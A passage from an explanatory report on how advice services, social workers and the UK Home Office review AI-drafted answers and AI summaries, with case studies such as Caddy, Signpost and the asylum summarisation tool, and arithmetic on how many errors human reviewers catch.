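In migrant counselling, whether advisers notice a chatbot's mistake probably depends on the client's question. An adviser can read an appeal deadline in the client's letter, so a chatbot adds little, and if she accepts a wrong suggestion from it, the client could lose the chance to appeal. When a client has an unusual combination of permit, family and benefits, the adviser may only be able to guess, so she should at least look up the rule the chatbot cites before dismissing its answer.

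## Review of AI drafts before they reach the client

The caseworkers in Los Angeles had to spot the chatbot's mistakes alone and from memory. An organisation can instead have a more experienced colleague check every AI draft before the adviser or the client receives it. How well this review protects clients depends on who reads the draft, what they can compare it with, how long they have and what happens when they reject it.

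### Caddy at Citizens Advice

Citizens Advice is a network of charities that gives free advice in England and Wales on benefits, debt, housing and other problems. Trainee advisers used to send difficult questions to a supervisor by chat. As demand grew, supervisors fell behind and clients waited longer. The branch for Stockport, Oldham, Rochdale and Trafford, in Greater Manchester, worked with a British government unit, the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, on an assistant called Caddy. UKAuthority's *i.AI and Citizens Advice develop AI assistant* reports that Caddy started in two centres.

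With Caddy, the client still talks to a human adviser, who types the client's question into the office chat program. Caddy searches GOV.UK and Citizens Advice's own guidance, drafts an answer with links, and sends it to a supervisor. The supervisor presses thumbs up or thumbs down and can add comments. According to the developers' guide, *Introducing Caddy*, the adviser sees the draft only if the supervisor approves it; otherwise she sees only the supervisor's comments. She then explains the answer to the client in her own words.

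An adviser who never sees a wrong draft can't be misled by it, which is an advantage over the set-up in Los Angeles. But the supervisor does see it, and may be misled in the same way. Rejecting a draft also means more work, because she then has to answer the question herself while the client waits.

In the United Kingdom, organisations need accreditation to give immigration advice. In SCVO's *Building Caddy*, Stuart Pearson of Citizens Advice explains that Caddy fits this requirement because a supervisor covered by the organisation's accreditation validates every answer.

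The pilot ran for four to six weeks in six local offices, according to Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice*. The government's summary, *Caddy*, attributes the results to a randomised controlled trial, in which the tool is assigned at random. Advisers used Caddy in more than 1,000 calls, and a control group worked without it.

- Supervisors judged 80 per cent of the drafts good enough to pass on unchanged.
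- A checked answer came back in about 4 minutes, compared with 10 minutes before.
- Advisers with Caddy were twice as likely to say they felt confident giving advice.
- They were 1.5 times as likely to say they could resolve the client's problem.

The 80 per cent is an approval rate, so it counts a wrong draft as a success if the supervisor missed the error. The other 20 per cent isn't an error rate, because supervisors may also reject drafts for being incomplete or badly worded. An independent expert would have to check a sample of approved drafts to estimate how many wrong answers reached clients. The last two results are advisers' own opinions, as UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* shows, and an adviser may feel confident about a wrong answer.

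Some drafts were weak because the two websites didn't cover specialised welfare and debt questions well enough. Others were weak because advisers had asked vague questions, so the team planned to train them to ask better ones and to have Caddy ask follow-up questions.

Some advisers also complained about having to wait for a supervisor in low-risk cases. A tool meant to relieve supervisors was sending every draft to them. A standard formula for queues explains why such waits can grow suddenly. If *u* is the share of the supervisor's time that checking takes up, then:

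average wait = time per check × *u* / (1 − *u*)

For checks that take 3 minutes on average, this gives:

| Drafts per hour | Share of the supervisor's time | Average wait before the check begins |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 3 minutes |
| 16 | 80% | 12 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 27 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 57 minutes |

The formula assumes a single supervisor, questions that arrive at random moments, and checks that vary widely in length. In a real office, advisers would give up or ask someone else long before the wait reached an hour, but by then the supervisor would already feel pressure to approve drafts quickly.

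Citizens Advice considered letting experienced advisers approve drafts themselves in low-risk cases. This would shorten the queue but put those advisers in the same position as the caseworkers in Los Angeles, except that they would have links to check. The team also wanted to build a bank of "100% accurate" answers that advisers could use without a supervisor, and perhaps later offer basic answers to clients directly. Because clients' circumstances differ and rules change, each stored answer would need a list of the facts it depends on and a date by which someone must recheck it.

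The government's *Building better frontline services* reports that Caddy now supports more than 40 local offices, with over 70 more on the waiting list. It also says Caddy sends answers for human checks "when needed", whereas originally a supervisor had to review every answer. If supervisors no longer review some answers, the trial's results don't apply to those answers.

### Signpost and the protection officers

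Signpost, a project of the aid organisation International Rescue Committee, has answered displaced people's questions on social media and messaging apps since 2015. Its advisers, called moderators, work with protection officers, who specialise in keeping people safe from violence and exploitation. By late 2024 the project was testing chatbots in 11 languages in El Salvador, Kenya, Greece and Italy, according to The Star's *AI could help scale humanitarian responses*. Local organisations vetted the information, and people took over complex or sensitive questions.

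In a set of answers for its staff, Signpost promised that AI would not replace moderators and said that chatbots were not enough to meet clients' complex needs. The chatbot's rules came partly from the moderators' handbook.

Signpost's *A Non-Technical Explainer* describes how a chatbot answers Abbas, a man in Baghdad who asks how to get a passport. The software searches almost 30,000 of the project's own articles and passes the relevant text to a language model with 166 standing instructions. It then checks the model's answer against 58 further rules and rewrites the answer if it breaks one. This takes seconds, so no person reads the answer before Abbas does. Staff write the articles and rules and test the chatbot beforehand.

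An automatic check can only enforce the rules it has. One of the 58 rules forbids the AI to invent sources "unless specifically instructed to", an exception that no advice service needs. Many of the published examples concern respect, violence or discrimination. An answer can satisfy all of them and still give the wrong address for the passport office. The filters that Mozilla.ai tested with asylum questions had a similar weakness. One of them approved an appeal deadline that it could not check.

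Testers judged the chatbot's answers on four measures, which Signpost based mainly on its principles for moderators:

| Measure | What a good answer does |
|---|---|
| Trauma-informed | Offers suitable emotional support and matches the client's tone |
| Client-centred | Addresses the client's own concern in simple language |
| Safety | Keeps information confidential, avoids opinions and stereotypes, and refers serious cases to an expert |
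| Managing expectations | Makes its limits clear and doesn't promise too much |

Signpost considered making accuracy a separate measure but left it out, deciding that the four measures covered some of the other factors it had discussed. A kind, clear and modest answer that gives the wrong deadline could therefore score well. A service that adopts these measures should add one for accuracy and have someone who knows the local rules score it.

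The fourth measure exists because protection officers noticed that the chatbots used "directive language", ordering clients in an authoritative tone to take action. Signpost prefers wording such as that contacting an organisation "would be a good first step". This makes sense because a chatbot that tells a woman to report her husband to the police has no information about whether he reads her messages or whether the police might detain her.

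Gentle wording works less well for legal requirements. "You may want to appeal within 14 days" makes the deadline sound optional. "If you want to challenge the decision, your appeal must arrive by 14 May" leaves the choice to the client but makes clear that the deadline is fixed.

According to the explainer, the chatbot makes mistakes, gives wrong answers and can be too empathetic, but the explainer doesn't include an error rate. Andre Heller, who led Signpost, reports 20 million users and 500,000 one-to-one consultations. These figures measure the reach of the whole service, including years before the chatbot existed, not the safety of the chatbot's answers.

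Signpost lost much of its funding in 2025, when the United States dismantled its aid agency and European governments moved money to defence. The International Rescue Committee merged the project's technical team with another, which ended its independence. According to Heller, the organisation plans to use AI on a larger scale and in more of its work from 2026.

### CAIA and PeerCoPilot

With some assistants, the professional writes the entire reply. CAIA, the email counselling assistant, shows its summaries and suggestions beside the client's messages. *CAIA in Practice* reports a four-week test in which 34 counsellors wrote to 13 trained students who played clients. The test produced 36 email conversations and 1,257 pieces of AI text.

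The software recorded which panels the counsellors opened. They opened suggestions for the next step in the counselling most often (17 per cent of all openings), followed by interpretations of the case (16 per cent). Counsellors had a panel open in 53 per cent of the sessions in which they typed a reply. These figures probably overstate how much they would use CAIA in ordinary work, because the researchers had asked them to explore the tools and comment on them, and they mostly opened the panels in the order they appeared on the screen.

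The counsellors left 58 comments, of which 33 were negative. The worst-received feature was a diagram of the people in the client's life, with 14 negative comments and one positive. It gave people the wrong roles and showed the same institution twice, and counsellors opened it less as their cases went on. The summaries sometimes contained information that the client had never given, or left out something crucial. Counsellors could check a doubtful point by hovering over a mark that displayed the original passage, but they would have had to reread the email to find an omission.

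Counsellors criticised the interpretations more often than they praised them, yet kept opening them. An interpretation can help a counsellor think about a case even if she disagrees with it, but a permit date is only useful if it is right. A migrant counselling service therefore can't assume that an assistant its staff enjoy using is accurate enough. The study also didn't measure whether CAIA improved the replies or how many errors ended up in them.

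PeerCoPilot helps people who have experienced mental illness or addiction themselves and now support others, a job known as peer provider. It drafts plans and questions and suggests services from a list of over 1,300 that staff at a New Jersey organisation have vetted. For benefits, it uses eligibility formulas that the developers translated by hand from government websites. Mo, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *PeerCoPilot*, compared it with a general chatbot based on GPT-4o mini:

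| | PeerCoPilot | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions with correct contact details | 100% | 56% |
| Suggestions with a bad link | 0% | 11% |
| Services that staff had vetted | 92% | 48% |
| Usefulness in a health case, out of 5 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Usefulness in a housing case, out of 5 | 3.7 | 4.4 |

PeerCoPilot did worse on housing because its list contained few housing services. A peer provider who checked every link would have found nothing wrong. The comparison covered only two cases, but many migrants need help with housing. One of the study's other scenarios involved an undocumented 19-year-old in temporary housing who needed a stable home and legal support.

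All nine peer providers who compared PeerCoPilot with a general chatbot were willing to use PeerCoPilot, though some answers were too long to read quickly. The six clients who tried both tended to prefer the general chatbot because it was simpler. Some of these clients needed a translator, and the researchers warn against generalising from the clients' comparison. In a separate test, three peer providers averaged 9 minutes 25 seconds to write a plan with PeerCoPilot and 10 minutes 20 seconds without it. Three people are too few to establish that the tool saves time, and none of the tests measured whether peer providers noticed mistakes.

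### What reviewers can compare a draft with

National Debtline, a British debt advice service, has tested AI drafts of the letters that confirm what an adviser told a client. *Harnessing AI to transform Confirmation of Advice letters* (Joseph, 2026) reports on two pilots with more than 500 letters. Advisers considered over 45 per cent ready to send without changes, and another 47 per cent needed only two or three minutes of editing. It is easier for an adviser to check a letter against a call they took than to check whether an unfamiliar rule is right.

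| Tool | Who checks the draft | What they can compare it with | Time available | After a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caddy | Supervisor | Linked guidance | Minutes, while the client waits | Adviser receives the supervisor's comments |
| Signpost's chatbot | Software | 58 written rules | Seconds | Software rewrites the answer |
| CAIA | Counsellor | The client's emails | Until the reply is due | Counsellor ignores or edits the text |
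| PeerCoPilot | Peer provider | Linked list of services | During the session | Peer provider looks elsewhere |
| National Debtline's letters | Adviser | The conversation with the client | After the call | Adviser edits the letter |

Caddy's supervisor probably knows the rules best of all these people but hasn't spoken to the client. If the adviser's question leaves out that the client was on a student permit, the draft may be correct for a different client, and the supervisor may approve it. The draft should list the assumed facts so the adviser can confirm them with the client while the supervisor checks the rule.

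A three-month experiment at England's Department for Education divided the work similarly. A central team of experts answers questions from regional officers, and an AI assistant searched the guidance for the experts. dxw's *Experimenting with generative AI to support delivery officers at DfE* (2026) reports that the assistant couldn't give good answers to questions that depended on local circumstances, but it helped an expert who knew those circumstances find the relevant passage of national guidance. dxw recommends such assistants where the documents are long, cover one subject and contain the answer, and where users can recognise a wrong answer.

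### How many wrong answers get through

Three numbers determine how many wrong answers prior review lets through:

wrong answers sent = drafts × share that are wrong × (1 − share of the wrong ones that reviewers catch)

If 10 per cent of 1,000 drafts are wrong and reviewers catch 60 per cent of those, 40 wrong drafts reach clients (1,000 × 0.10 × 0.40). One client in 25 then gets a wrong answer that a person has approved. The next table gives the number of wrong answers per 1,000 drafts for other rates.

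| Drafts that are wrong | Reviewers catch 20% | Reviewers catch 60% | Reviewers catch 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 40 | 10 |
| 5% | 40 | 20 | 5 |
| 2% | 16 | 8 | 2 |

The 60 per cent is only an example. When a suggestion was wrong, the caseworkers in Los Angeles answered correctly 18.5 per cent of the time. At that rate, about 82 of the 100 wrong drafts would lead to wrong advice. A supervisor with links to the sources should do better.

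Reviewers also reject correct drafts. If they reject 5 per cent of the 900 correct ones, they stop 45 correct answers along with the 60 wrong ones. Each needless rejection takes time, and the answer that replaces the draft may be wrong.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

A better language model should produce fewer wrong drafts, but part of the benefit may be lost if reviewers become less careful. In an extreme case shown in the table, the share of wrong drafts falls from 10 to 5 per cent, but the share of these that reviewers catch falls from 60 to 20 per cent, so 40 wrong answers per 1,000 drafts still go out.

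There are several reasons to expect some decline. A supervisor who has approved 49 correct drafts in a row has learned that close reading rarely changes the result, so she will tend to read the fiftieth faster. She also gets little practice at spotting mistakes. The remaining mistakes are probably subtler too, since better models are more likely to avoid the obvious ones. And when mistakes are rare, most of her suspicions turn out to be wrong, which discourages her from acting on the next one.

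That last problem appears in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), in which law students checked court files to see whether debt collection cases met several legal requirements. A complete record of who had owned the debt was missing in only 6 of 204 reviews. Students working without AI found 3 of the 6 and raised about 22 false alarms, a figure calculated from the published rates. By contrast, they found 91 per cent of the 32 cases with a problem in the date of the last payment. Rarity isn't the only possible explanation, because tracing a debt's owners also takes more reasoning, and six cases is a very small sample.

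### Quoted sources

The same study provides some of the best evidence for showing reviewers the original text. It looks at default judgments, which courts grant to the side that sued when the other side doesn't respond. In Los Angeles, debtors respond to only 6 per cent of debt collection cases, so court staff may be the only people who check the creditor's papers. The researchers built an assistant that suggests whether each requirement for a default judgment is met and quotes the passages it relies on.

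The software retrieves the relevant pages, and a language model selects quotations from them. The software then looks for each quotation in the original file and discards any it can't find. The model writes its recommendation only after this check. This order prevents invented quotations from reaching the reviewer, though a real quotation can still be irrelevant or misinterpreted.

After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students were randomly assigned to review 12 cases each with or without the AI assistant. Those with the assistant judged about 94 per cent of requirements correctly, compared with 88 per cent for the others, and took about a quarter less time. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but accepted some wrong recommendations on requirements that students without it had judged correctly.

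The experiment tested the assistant as a whole, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the quotations. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research that supports using quotations. In that research, explanations of how an AI had reached its answer made people more likely to accept wrong answers, while evidence that people could check reduced this tendency.

The assistant saved the most time where students would otherwise have had to search many pages for a fact. It is well suited to finding an appeal deadline in a long decision letter, since a supervisor can check the quoted line in seconds. A quotation is less helpful when the draft leaves out an exception, such as one for student permits, that appears three paragraphs later. The reviewer should therefore see the whole section, with the quoted line highlighted.

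### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who reads the draft first may never think of a different answer. An organisation could ask reviewers to write down their own answer before seeing the draft. ChatBench, the experiment with test questions, indirectly supports this, because people who answered alone before using the chatbot kept most of their correct answers. It didn't test supervisors or advice about rules.

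Writing an answer before seeing the AI draft takes about as long as working without AI, which makes it impractical for routine questions such as those about opening hours. The supervisor could instead write down only the decisive point, such as the deadline or whether the client qualifies. The software would then show the draft and highlight any difference.

A milder method, known as Evaluative AI, lays out the evidence for and against possible answers and leaves the choice to the person. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) compared it with ordinary AI explanations among people reporting illegal content online. It helped most when the AI's answer was wrong but close to correct, and it reduced the harm such errors did to people's accuracy. It didn't stop people from asking platforms to remove too much when the AI had interpreted the law too broadly. Many wrong answers in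 migrant counselling are close to correct, such as the right rule applied to the wrong group, so the method is worth testing there.

### Confidence scores and drafts that nobody reads

A confidence score is the software's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. It is useful only if it matches how often the answers are right, so that about 90 per cent of answers scored 90 are correct. A service can test this by having experts check a few dozen answers at each score level. If the software also gives high scores to invented deadlines, showing the scores to reviewers will do harm.

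Scores could also decide which drafts a supervisor reads. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, and the 200 with the lowest scores include 60 of the wrong ones. If the supervisor reads only these 200, she has five times as long for each. Even if she catches 90 per cent of the mistakes in them, she misses 6 and never sees the other 40, so 46 wrong answers go out. If she read all 1,000 drafts and caught 60 per cent of the mistakes, 40 would go out. The two results are close, but with selective review, any type of mistake that the software always scores highly can continue for years.

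*Beyond accuracy* (2026) makes the general point that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, however competent the reviewers are. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation in which AI flags suspicious food assistance cases, gives some support for combining review of flagged cases with ordinary review of others. When the AI flagged 60 per cent of the errors it could detect, reviewing only flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to the error target. Adding ordinary review raised this to 25. Without ordinary review, even flagging every detectable error brought only 21 jurisdictions to the target. These results depend on assumed rates and concern payments rather than advice. But ordinary review helped because people can find errors that the software cannot detect, and this applies to advice as well.

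### Planted errors, second readers and random audits

An organisation can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by planting wrong drafts among the real ones. Caddy would suit this because it sits between the supervisor and the adviser, so it could withhold a planted draft that the supervisor approved. The adviser would get a correct answer instead, and the supervisor would learn at once what she had missed. Reviewers would also see errors more often, which might keep them alert.

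Planting more drafts gives a more precise estimate of the supervisors' catch rate. If they catch 12 out of 20, their true rate could be from about 36 to 81 per cent. If they catch 60 out of 100, the range narrows to between 50 and 70 per cent. A small office would need months to plant 100 drafts, so it could pool its results with those of other offices. Supervisors should know that tests take place and that the results won't be used to punish them, or they may reject drafts to be safe.

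The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* argues that the European Union should require tests of the people who supervise AI. In one experiment it reports, people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. It also mentions child welfare experts in the United Kingdom who did correct an algorithm's wrong advice. Because the results differ so much between settings, an organisation can't infer from somebody else's study what share of errors its own reviewers will catch.

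A second reader should catch some of what the first one misses. If each independently catches 60 per cent of mistakes, only 16 of the 100 wrong drafts get past both. In practice, both may overlook the same subtle errors. If the second reader catches only 30 per cent of what the first missed, 28 wrong drafts get through. Careful readers also disagree. In the court study, trained assistants spent an average of 14 minutes on each case, yet two of them agreed on the date of the last payment in only 88 per cent of cases. The researchers therefore added a third reader and used the majority's answer.

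The second reader should review the draft without seeing the first reader's decision, and preferably have knowledge the first lacks. In Ireland, an immigration solicitor found mistakes in Tara's answers that officials had approved. Having two people read every draft would double the review work, so a service could use a second reader only for appeals, refusals and anything the client has to sign.

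Random audits cost less than reviewing every draft. Each month, an expert checks a random sample of the answers clients have received, without time pressure. If 4 per cent of answers are wrong, a sample of 50 has a 13 per cent chance of containing no wrong answers, and a sample of 100 has a less than 2 per cent chance. The sample must include answers that skipped human review. The service also needs a way to contact the client when the audit finds a mistake, ideally before a deadline passes.

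### Guidance, authority and time to reject a draft

Reviewers may know that an AI tool is flawed and still follow it. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* describes how the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan. Some worked alone, while others received recommendations from an AI that took gender and nationality into account, or from one that ignored both.

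The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned users of the discriminatory AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. These users still followed its recommendations as much as others followed the fair AI's. Their choices disadvantaged women and Italians, whereas professionals working without AI had slightly favoured women. Neither group followed its AI very closely, and most participants would have earned more by accepting every recommendation. They also applied their own preferences, such as favouring applicants from their own country.

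The result gives reason to doubt that a notice such as "AI can make mistakes" will make supervisors more careful, although choosing between applicants is different from checking a rule. In follow-up interviews, professionals asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. They also tended to put their employer's interests above their own view of what was fair. A supervisor whose manager praises short response times may do the same.

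*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) recommends guidelines for overriding the AI, a way to justify overrides, and monitoring of the final outcomes. These recommendations came from interviews and workshops, and the paper's experiment didn't test them. In migrant counselling, a guideline could tell supervisors to reject any draft that gives a deadline without quoting the line it comes from. Written reasons for rejections would help developers find recurring mistakes. But if only rejections need a reason, approving becomes the easier choice, so for important answers supervisors should also have to mark the sentence that supports their approval.

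These checks only work if the supervisor has time to do them. At the court in Los Angeles, staff have about four minutes to check a request against more than a dozen requirements, or less than 20 seconds for each. In a sample of 92 requests, the court rejected none on the requirements that the researchers examined, although 6 had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment. In an experiment, students without AI had up to ten minutes and a checklist, and they rejected 73 per cent of the cases with such defects. The experiment didn't vary the time limit, so the checklist or the students' knowledge that they were in a study may explain part of the difference.

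A service can time a few dozen careful checks and use the result to limit how many drafts each supervisor receives. If a careful check takes 3 minutes and the average wait shouldn't exceed 3 minutes, the limit in the queue example is 10 drafts an hour, even though 20 checks would fit into that hour. When more questions come in, the adviser can offer to call the client back that afternoon, and the supervisor can take questions with a close deadline first.

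## Session notes, summaries and stored conversations

People can read a case note for years, whereas a supervisor usually reads an AI draft once, while the question is still fresh. Suppose an adviser records an hour's conversation with a client and software summarises it in one page. The adviser corrects the summary and saves it in the case file. Two years later, a colleague, lawyer or official who has never met the client may rely on it.

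### How a conversation becomes a record

Note-taking software first transcribes the session using speech recognition, usually labelling who spoke. A language model then summarises the transcript according to instructions, often a template with headings such as housing, health and next steps. The adviser edits the summary and copies it into the case file.

At 150 words a minute, an hour of talk comes to about 9,000 words. A one-page summary has about 500, so the model leaves out more than nine words in ten. Greetings and repetition account for some of this, but the model can also drop the few words that show how sure a client is or how she knows something. In this invented example, the client is an asylum seeker:

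| Stage | Wording |
|---|---|
| Client, in the session | "The police came to our house twice. I was only there the second time. My mother told me about the first." |
| Transcript | The same three sentences |
| AI summary | "Police came to the client's home twice." |
| Adviser's edit | "Client had two encounters with police at her home." |
| Client, in her asylum interview a year later | "I saw the police at our house once." |

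The summary is true, but it leaves out how the client knew about the first visit. The adviser then tries to improve the wording from memory and makes it false. If an official later reads the note, the client seems to have changed her story. She can't explain the difference because she has never seen the note.

A client can see a chatbot's wrong answer and may question it, but she rarely sees the notes that software writes about her. By the time anyone doubts the notes, the recording of the session may no longer exist, and later readers have little reason to question notes that a professional has approved. Colleagues may also copy an error into a referral or a court report, or have software summarise the whole file. The documents then agree only because they repeat the same mistake.

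### AI notes in British social work

The best evidence on such notes comes from social work. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that social workers spend at least 68 per cent of their time on text, so a tool that writes for them is attractive.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, studied these tools in 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to a summary by the advice organisation CASCAIDr (2026). The researchers carried out 39 interviews, mostly with social workers who had used the tools. They also spoke to managers who buy and evaluate the tools and to experts from industry and universities. Oliver Bruff of the institute describes the findings in *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a CELCIS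 webinar transcript.

Even the most enthusiastic users had found errors. One social worker found that a draft note mentioned signs of suicidal thoughts, which the client had never talked about. She removed the passage before the note went into the council's system. Other notes contained misspelt names or named the wrong people. Some included the weather or a family's pets but left out what mattered, such as a child's distress about the parents' violent arguments. One social worker called her tool's language about children "horrific" and spent a lot of time rewriting it.

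Some of these errors got past the check. In Professional Social Work's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, a social worker describes wrong names and a conversation about a cat that ended up in a child's file because nobody had proofread the note properly. Interviewees told the institute about errors in their colleagues' notes but felt sure they had corrected those in their own. Some of them must have missed errors without knowing it.

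The benefits were also considerable. Some social workers halved the time they spent on documents, while others occasionally saved two or three minutes. One worker was able to see four times as many people in a month. Others stopped working at night and at weekends, and several felt more present in meetings because they no longer had to type.

The interviews can't show how often errors occur or whether the notes are worse than handwritten ones, which also contain mistakes. Councils mostly measured time saved and paid less attention to the quality of the records. In Canada, Ontario's auditor general examined the accuracy of software that doctors use for the same purpose. Most of the approved tools produced inaccurate, incomplete or invented notes, according to the OECD's *Ontario Medical AI Scribes Found to Produce Dangerous Errors and Hallucinations* (2026).

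### What a two-minute check can find

The councils made social workers responsible for checking and correcting every note, but there was little agreement on what a proper check involves. Some went through the text line by line, which took so long that they saved no time. Others skimmed it for about two minutes and pasted it into the system.

An adviser who reads 250 words a minute can read the 500-word summary in two minutes, but the 9,000-word transcript would take another 36. A two-minute check can therefore catch a cat that doesn't belong in the file, or a remark about suicide that she doesn't remember. She can only notice that the client was at home only for the second police visit if she remembers it, and she has less reason to remember it if she didn't take notes.

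How managers use the saved time therefore affects accuracy. One manager in the institute's study wanted to know whether the tool would let social workers make two home visits a day instead of one, which would give them twice as many notes to check. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work in Dumfries and Galloway in Scotland, told the webinar that his council had decided against giving staff more cases. The council requires staff to edit every note, and managers then check the notes again. In its pilot, staff saved up to nine hours a week on average. Morgan also said that families trust the record because they can see it, but an invented sentence looks just as convincing as an accurate one.

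To test how people react to such tools, Meers and colleagues asked carers in England to imagine an assessment of somebody's care needs. Participants were randomly assigned to read that the social worker took handwritten notes, used an AI summary and checked it afterwards, or used an AI summary, with no mention of a check.

Ratings were much lower on almost every question when the scenario didn't mention a human check. With a check, participants rated the AI version higher than handwritten notes for transparency and for giving enough information for a fair decision, but lower for privacy and for treating the person as more than a case. The scenario only mentioned the check, so participants couldn't judge its quality. A service that promises clients a human check may therefore gain their trust even if staff spend only two minutes on each note.

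### Software that reads the case file

Once notes are in a file, an organisation can also use AI to search them for patterns. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, tried this with a large Canadian child welfare agency. The agency worried that it stayed involved with some families longer than necessary, and wanted to see how each family was progressing towards the goals in its service plan. One such goal was for a child to grow up with parents who handle conflict in a healthy way.

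The researchers used one program to sort the plans and case notes into themes. They then used a language model, Llama 3.1, to identify which notes contained information relevant to a family's goals, and compared its labels with their own. They found such tools could help caseworkers by flagging progress or departures from the plan. However, the tools failed to detect how a case was developing when this required a trained social worker's judgement, which is where staff would most have wanted help.

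An organisation that uses AI to decide which clients need a call should not treat a lack of recorded problems as a sign that all is well, because the same note can describe progress or trouble. If a note records that a father left the room when an argument began, he may have learned to calm down, or he may have stopped talking to his wife. A caseworker who knows the family may be able to tell which, but the software has only the note. Similarly, a client whose file says "did not attend" could have solved her problem or been afraid to come.

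### Summaries of asylum interviews

The UK Home Office uses AI summaries on a much larger scale. The officials who read them decide whether a person gets protection, so this is decision-making rather than counselling. But the software does the same work as a counselling note-taker, and more is known about how people check it.

The Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to summarise interview transcripts, which can be 50 pages or longer. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports on two eight-week pilots in 2024. The tool was used by 60 officials in the first pilot and 45 in the second, and each pilot had a comparison group of 15 who worked without it. Officials with a summary spent an average of 23 minutes less reviewing each transcript, a saving of 32 per cent, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72.

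Of the 26 officials who answered the survey after the first pilot, 77 per cent said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42 per cent thought it contained the right amount of information. Some complained that it didn't show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers had left out these references to keep the pilot technically simple. Without them, an official who doubts a sentence has to search the transcript for its source.

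The Home Office also compared a sample of decisions made with and without the tool and found that their quality was similar. However, specialists had read every summary before the officials saw it and had removed the 9 per cent that were inaccurate or incomplete. The comparison therefore doesn't show how the tool affects decisions when officials receive unchecked summaries.

All asylum caseworkers have had the tool since April 2026. In October, the campaign group Open Rights Group published figures from ministers' letters, parliamentary answers and freedom of information requests. The table combines the pilot evaluation with the figures in Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*:

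| | Pilots, 2024 | Full use, April to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries that experts checked | All | 203, or about 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 |
| Summaries that failed | 9% | 22% at the first stage, and 30 of 56 at the second |

It is unclear what counted as a failure in 2026 or how the experts chose the 56 summaries for the second stage. Open Rights Group gives the second result as 15 per cent, which appears to be 30 of all 203 summaries. If those 30 had passed the first stage, about 37 per cent of the sample failed across the two stages. If the second stage re-examined doubtful cases, the final figure could be as low as 15 per cent. Both figures are higher than the pilot's 9 per cent, although the experts may have applied a stricter standard.

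A random sample of 203 summaries is large enough to estimate an error rate, even though it is only 0.3 per cent of the total. If 22 per cent of the sample failed, the true rate would probably be between 16 and 28 per cent. The more serious problem is that checking a sample corrects only the summaries in it. At a failure rate of 22 per cent, about 15,400 of the 70,000 summaries would be unfit for use, and the experts would have found 45 of them at the first stage. The officials who read the rest would have to catch the errors themselves.

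The Home Office presents these officials as the safeguard. According to *Asylum*, a minister's written answer to parliament (Norris, 2026), the tool is an aid that cannot decide a claim, officials must read all the evidence before they decide, and routine quality checks assess whether they considered every document. *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*, a UA.News summary of a Guardian report, says the department added in October that trained specialists make the decisions and that it plans to publish new evaluation results.

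Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, object that caseworkers don't have to check the summary against the original. An official can follow the rule and read the entire transcript without comparing the two. If she reads the summary first, she may also miss the sentence about the mother. The Home Office reports that none of the 11 officials it interviewed thought the summaries had influenced their decisions, but people are often unaware of such influence.

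Officials also have little time for careful comparison. Tuckett (2026), in *An inspection of asylum casework*, reports on an inspection in the second half of 2025, before the summaries came into general use. About 84 per cent of decision-makers who answered a survey believed senior managers put quantity before quality. The Home Office wanted at least 75 per cent of decisions to receive one of the two highest quality scores. The inspectors calculated that 54 per cent did so in the year to October 2025, while the department calculated 62 per cent.

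The inspectors also found interviews in which officials asked applicants to keep their answers short. Even a perfect summary of such an interview would omit whatever the applicant had no time to explain.

It isn't clear that the tool has made the system faster either. Open Rights Group calculated that the monthly number of initial decisions since April 2026 was about 42 per cent lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time between interview and decision had grown by 29 per cent. These figures don't show that the summaries slowed anyone down, because many other things affect them, but they do show that saving 23 minutes on one task doesn't necessarily shorten the wait for a decision.

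The Home Office still doesn't tell asylum claimants when it uses AI to summarise their cases, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. Claimants can't see or correct these summaries, although only they know what they meant. The *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), which the group commissioned from barristers, concludes that denying claimants the chance to correct wrong summaries of their personal data could breach data protection law. The opinion is one side's legal advice, not a court ruling.

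Outsiders also have trouble checking the tool. The Home Office has refused to publish the instructions it gives the model. It also refused a request for details of the pilot evaluation, and the Information Commissioner decided that it was entitled to do so (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026).

### What a recording reveals and who can obtain it

An accurate record can also harm a client if the wrong person obtains it. A voice recording is riskier than a transcript because it contains more than words. Anyone with another sample of the client's voice can try to match the two, so removing her name doesn't make the recording anonymous. Her accent may suggest where she grew up, as shown by the language detector that confused accents with languages. A listener may also guess her age, hear that she is ill or frightened, or notice a second person in the room who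 isn't supposed to live there. Some of these guesses will be wrong, and a wrong guess about a person's origin could damage an asylum claim.

One conversation can leave copies in several places. Who can obtain them depends on the supplier's contract and the country's laws, but these are the possibilities an organisation should ask about:

| Copy | Where it may be | Who might obtain it |
|---|---|---|
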